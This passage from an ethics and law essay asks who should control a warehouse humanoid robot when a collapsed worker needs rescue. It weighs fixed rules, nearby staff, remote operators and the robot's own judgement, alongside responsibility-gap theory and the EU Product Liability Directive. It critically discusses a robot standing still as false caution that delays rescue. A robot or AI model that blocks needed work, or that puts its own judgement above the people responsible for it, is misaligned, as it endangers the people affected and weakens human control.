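The objection here is that the operator may see very little. The tote may hide the worker, and a forward-facing camera doesn't show the stretcher. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias gives an extreme example. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks we wouldn't hold the technician responsible. A warehouse operator has a far shorter delay but could offer part of the same excuse, especially if alarms from other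 robots arrive at the same time.

Finally, the robot could rely on its own judgement.

1. The robot is always present and can react in a fraction of a second.
2. Its planner can take account of facts that no fixed rule mentions, such as the stretcher.
3. If no person can decide in time, the only alternative is a rule that may not fit.
4. Therefore, the robot should decide.

But the planner is probably least reliable in scenes unlike its training, which are the scenes where this argument would let it decide. A robot constitution wouldn't remove this weakness. Also, nobody can make the robot explain itself and bear the consequences.

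| | Fixed rule | Nearest able person | Remote operator | Robot's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the scene | None of this particular scene | Usually the best | Partial, through cameras | Partial, through sensors |
| Time needed | Almost none | Seconds | Often tens of seconds | A second or so |
| Competence | Tested, but on other cases | Knows the workplace, may not know the robot | Trained on the robot | Doubtful in unfamiliar scenes |
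| Conflict of interest | Manufacturer favours what it can defend in court | Small, apart from fear of blame | Employer wants the robot back at work | None of its own, but its training reflects its makers' choices |
| Answerability | Manufacturer | Limited, after an honest mistake | Operator and employer | Only through the companies behind it |

### Two seconds or two minutes

No candidate comes first on every count, and small changes to the case alter the ranking.

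| Version of the case | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds to act | Fixed rule | Robot's judgement | Nearest person | Remote operator |
| Two minutes, trained colleague nearby | Nearest person | Remote operator | Fixed rule | Robot's judgement |
| Two minutes, nobody nearby | Remote operator | Fixed rule | Robot's judgement | – |
| Two minutes, only a visitor nearby | Remote operator | Fixed rule | Nearest person | Robot's judgement |

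If a worker collapses right in front of a moving robot, a fast response matters most. With the braking figures used earlier, a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second can stop in 0.6 seconds and about half a metre. A person needs about that long to notice and start shouting. "Stop if a person is on the floor" is therefore a good rule for the first two seconds, and it doesn't hinder rescuers because they haven't arrived yet.

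The same rule becomes harmful over two minutes. A colleague who has trained with the robot can look both ways, ask the stretcher party to wait and have the robot walk out. The operator is the second choice to decide, with better knowledge of the machine but a worse view. Since both people have time to decide, there is no need to depend on the robot's judgement.

If nobody is nearby, the most useful thing the robot can do is raise the alarm. The operator should then move it out of the aisle quickly, because it can move most safely before the rescuers come in. If the aisle behind it is empty, the robot can back out eight metres in 16 seconds at half a metre per second. If the connection fails, a fixed rule could have the robot call for help and retrace its steps while its sensors show a clear path.

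A visitor can tell the operator whether the worker is breathing and where the stretcher is. But the visitor doesn't know how the robot moves, so the operator should give the commands.

A fixed rule should therefore cover the first seconds, and a person should take over once somebody is able to. The employer has to say beforehand who that person is, or the colleague may tell the robot to back out while the operator tells it to stay. One common answer is that the robot should follow the more cautious instruction.

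### Easy to tighten, hard to widen

The general principle behind that answer is that anyone may tighten a limit but only a few people may widen one. The best argument for it concerns how much a person has to know. Let *p* be the chance that the robot will injure someone if it carries on, *H* the harm of an injury and *c* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile if *pH* > *c*, or

*p* > *c*/*H*.

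If an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a needless two-minute stop, stopping the robot makes sense whenever the chance of injury is above 1 in 10,000. A visitor who feels uneasy about how a robot is moving can reasonably think the chance is higher than that.

Someone who wants to let the robot pass closer than its limit allows, to save the same two minutes, has to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*T* rule used earlier, this takes about 30,000 close passes without an injury. Hardly anyone on the floor can therefore know enough to widen a robot's limit, even though a person needs to know very little to stop one.

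The number of people matters as well. If five people are near the robot and each has a 40% chance of noticing a danger and stopping the robot, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If all five could also widen the limit, and each had a 2% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. These figures assume that people notice dangers and make mistakes independently, which is only roughly true.

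The argument holds only if stopping does little harm, but in the aisle a two-minute delay could lower the worker's chance of survival by 14 to 20 percentage points. If backing out carries a 1% chance of breaking a rescuer's foot, standing still is clearly the worse choice. Standing still looks cautious only because people usually compare it with continuing to work.

The manufacturer could deal with much of this by assessing a slow retreat before sale and letting anyone order it. At 0.1 metres per second, a rigid 129-kilogram robot stays below all the contact speeds calculated earlier, including the 0.12 metres per second for the face. Backing out eight metres would take 80 seconds, so a trained person might be allowed to choose a faster pace once the rescuers had stepped aside. Ordering the retreat wouldn't relax any limit, because the manufacturer would already have approved it. The robot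 would have to stop pushing as soon as it met resistance, and it could still fall.

Sometimes the only way out requires relaxing a limit, for instance when the robot has to pass within a few centimetres of the worker. An employer could name one person on each shift who may suspend the distance limit for one robot, for a few minutes and at very low speed. In the EU, the robot would need a built-in rescue mode of the kind described earlier.

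People can also misuse a robot's stop button. Someone might press it to annoy a supervisor or hold up deliveries during a pay dispute, and a thief might stop a robot to empty its tote. These risks justify making each button stop only one robot and recording who pressed it, but not restricting who may press it. The employer can investigate repeated stops afterwards, but if it punishes honest mistakes, careful people will also hesitate to press the button.

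Production pressure is probably a bigger problem than abuse, because it makes people stop work too rarely. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reports that a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Park notes that nobody has settled whether the manufacturer or the operator pays for lost production when a humanoid halts to prevent damage. If the loss counts against a team's output, a worker might not press the stop button even though she is allowed to.

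Loosening a robot's limits can go unnoticed and look like good work. A supervisor who raises the robot's speed setting may get credit for moving more totes long before anyone gets hurt. An employer that wants to prevent this should not count time lost to stops against output targets, and should review every change that gives the robot more freedom.

### When nobody seems responsible

Suppose the robot backs into a rescuer because of something it learned during months in that warehouse. Matthias argues there may then be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.

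An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual that describes what it will do. Someone who uses the machine as described takes control of it and responsibility for it. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement, because neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. Matthias calls the result the responsibility gap.

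He illustrates it with an imagined version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

Matthias thinks society can't avoid the gap by giving up machines that learn, because tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complex for simpler machines. That reason is weak in a warehouse, where a firm can move totes with a conveyor or keep its humanoids behind a fence. If the firm lets them walk in open aisles, it can be held responsible for that choice even though it couldn't predict the step that hurt the rescuer.

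He also says that statistics about a machine's performance don't help with responsibility, because they don't guarantee that it won't make an error. Yet engineers routinely take responsibility for failure rates. A manufacturer that sells a safety function as failing less than once in a million hours is responsible for that figure, even though it doesn't know when a failure will happen.

The remaining responsibility gap is narrower. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the robot's step backwards, but somebody can still owe the rescuer compensation. Matthias makes the gap look wider than it is by mostly treating moral and legal responsibility together, though he acknowledges that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

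### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would rather prevent the gap by design. They start from "meaningful human control", a phrase that became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons, and observe that a person's presence isn't enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no real control over what happens. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

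The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Image software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background did not meet this condition. It gave good answers on its test pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a robot that stops for any low object on the floor might stop for the collapsed worker, but it would also stop for a dropped coat and wouldn't move when the stretcher arrived.

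The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could easily happen with a humanoid. The manufacturer's engineers might know that it can't recognise a stretcher, while the shift supervisor, who would have to answer for an accident, assumes that it can.

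Their account is useful because it applies before an accident. Users must check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible. They also point out that engineers can change the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving vehicles separate lanes. An employer could keep humanoids out of aisles too narrow for a stretcher to pass them, and the problem would rarely arise.

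However, the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A robot that keeps working around a collapsed colleague because its owner cares only about output could satisfy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say that meaningful human control is necessary for a good system but not sufficient. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the account that must be resolved before designers can apply it. Designers can therefore use the two conditions to rule out a bad arrangement, such as relying on an operator who can't see the aisle, but not to choose between the colleague and the operator when both understand the robot.

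### The person who takes the blame

Even if nobody had proper control, the public may still blame someone, and Elish argues that it is often the person closest to the machine. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. Two of them had mostly monitored automated aircraft. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At one point the wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the error, the warning came back. The aircraft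 hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, even though someone else had suspended a limit on the car by disabling its automatic braking.

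Elish's evidence is limited to a few famous accidents and mainly American perceptions of them, and she notes that some accidents don't fit the pattern. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. An operator can also have too little control and still be careless, like the Uber driver, who had been looking down.

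Her argument still applies to the robot in the aisle. Suppose a company gives its remote operator "final authority", but the alarm arrives only ten seconds before the robot backs into the stretcher. The company can blame the operator for the collision, but it hasn't given anyone control of the robot. It should rely on the operator only if the operator has a clear view and enough time to act, and it should test both in staged emergencies. A colleague who tells the robot to back out needs similar protection from blame, or nobody will dare to give the order next time.

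### Should liability follow authority?

There is a good case that whoever had the power to decide should pay for the damage. Companies that bear the cost of a bad limit have a reason to choose a better one, and it seems unfair to charge people for decisions they couldn't influence. But if the person in charge were always liable, a sensible person would refuse to take charge in an emergency. An injured rescuer would also have to find out who had been in charge, and it might be a colleague who couldn't pay.

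The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), avoids both problems by making the manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026, so it should apply to humanoids that Volvo buys for Ghent in 2027. Software counts as a product, so the maker of a defective AI model can be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer if that manufacturer built the model into the robot or agreed to its inclusion.

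Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which is in effect a reply to Matthias. This closes most of the gap in compensation but leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

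In one respect, the directive ties liability closely to authority. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from the lack of a necessary safety update that was within its control to provide. The European Union counts a manufacturer as having control for as long as it can supply updates. An integrator that substantially modifies a robot without the manufacturer's consent and puts it into service becomes liable as a manufacturer.

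The directive also offers some protection against moral crumple zones. If a defective robot hits the rescuer after a colleague gave it a bad command, the manufacturer still owes the rescuer full compensation. Whether the manufacturer can recover part of that from anyone else depends on national law. According to the preamble, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing its dangers, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. So a warning to use the robot only in empty aisles would probably not protect the manufacturer much.

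A digital service counts as part of the product if the manufacturer controls it and the robot can't perform one of its functions without it. Remote steering might qualify, but it is unclear whether a human operator with a headset is a "digital service". According to the preamble, a product may be defective if it doesn't stay safe when its internet connection drops. A manufacturer therefore takes a legal risk if its robot can't clear the aisle without reaching an operator.

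Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. It should fail in the aisle case, because anyone can find out that people sometimes collapse in warehouses. The directive doesn't make an employer liable merely for sending a sound robot to an unsuitable place, so the employer can be liable for that decision only under other national laws. The directive also doesn't cover lost production, so it doesn't answer Park's question.

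The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume the defect or the link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI works. This should help a rescuer whose foot the robot has broken.

It would do much less for the family of the worker on the floor. Suppose she had a 50% chance of survival with a clear aisle, and the robot's delay cut it to 40%. If she dies, the chance that the delay caused her death is (50 − 40)/(100 − 40), or about 17%. Even if the delay had cut her chance of survival to zero, the figure would be only 50%. A court that asks whether the robot probably caused her death would have to answer no, although some countries, such as France, compensate people for a lost chance.

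A manufacturer that considers only its liability will therefore program the robot to stand still. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring every humanoid sold for shared aisles to have a tested way to clear the aisle. Courts would then presume that a robot without one was defective. The manufacturer could still use the survival figures to dispute the cause of a death, but a regulator could take the robot off the market before anyone died.
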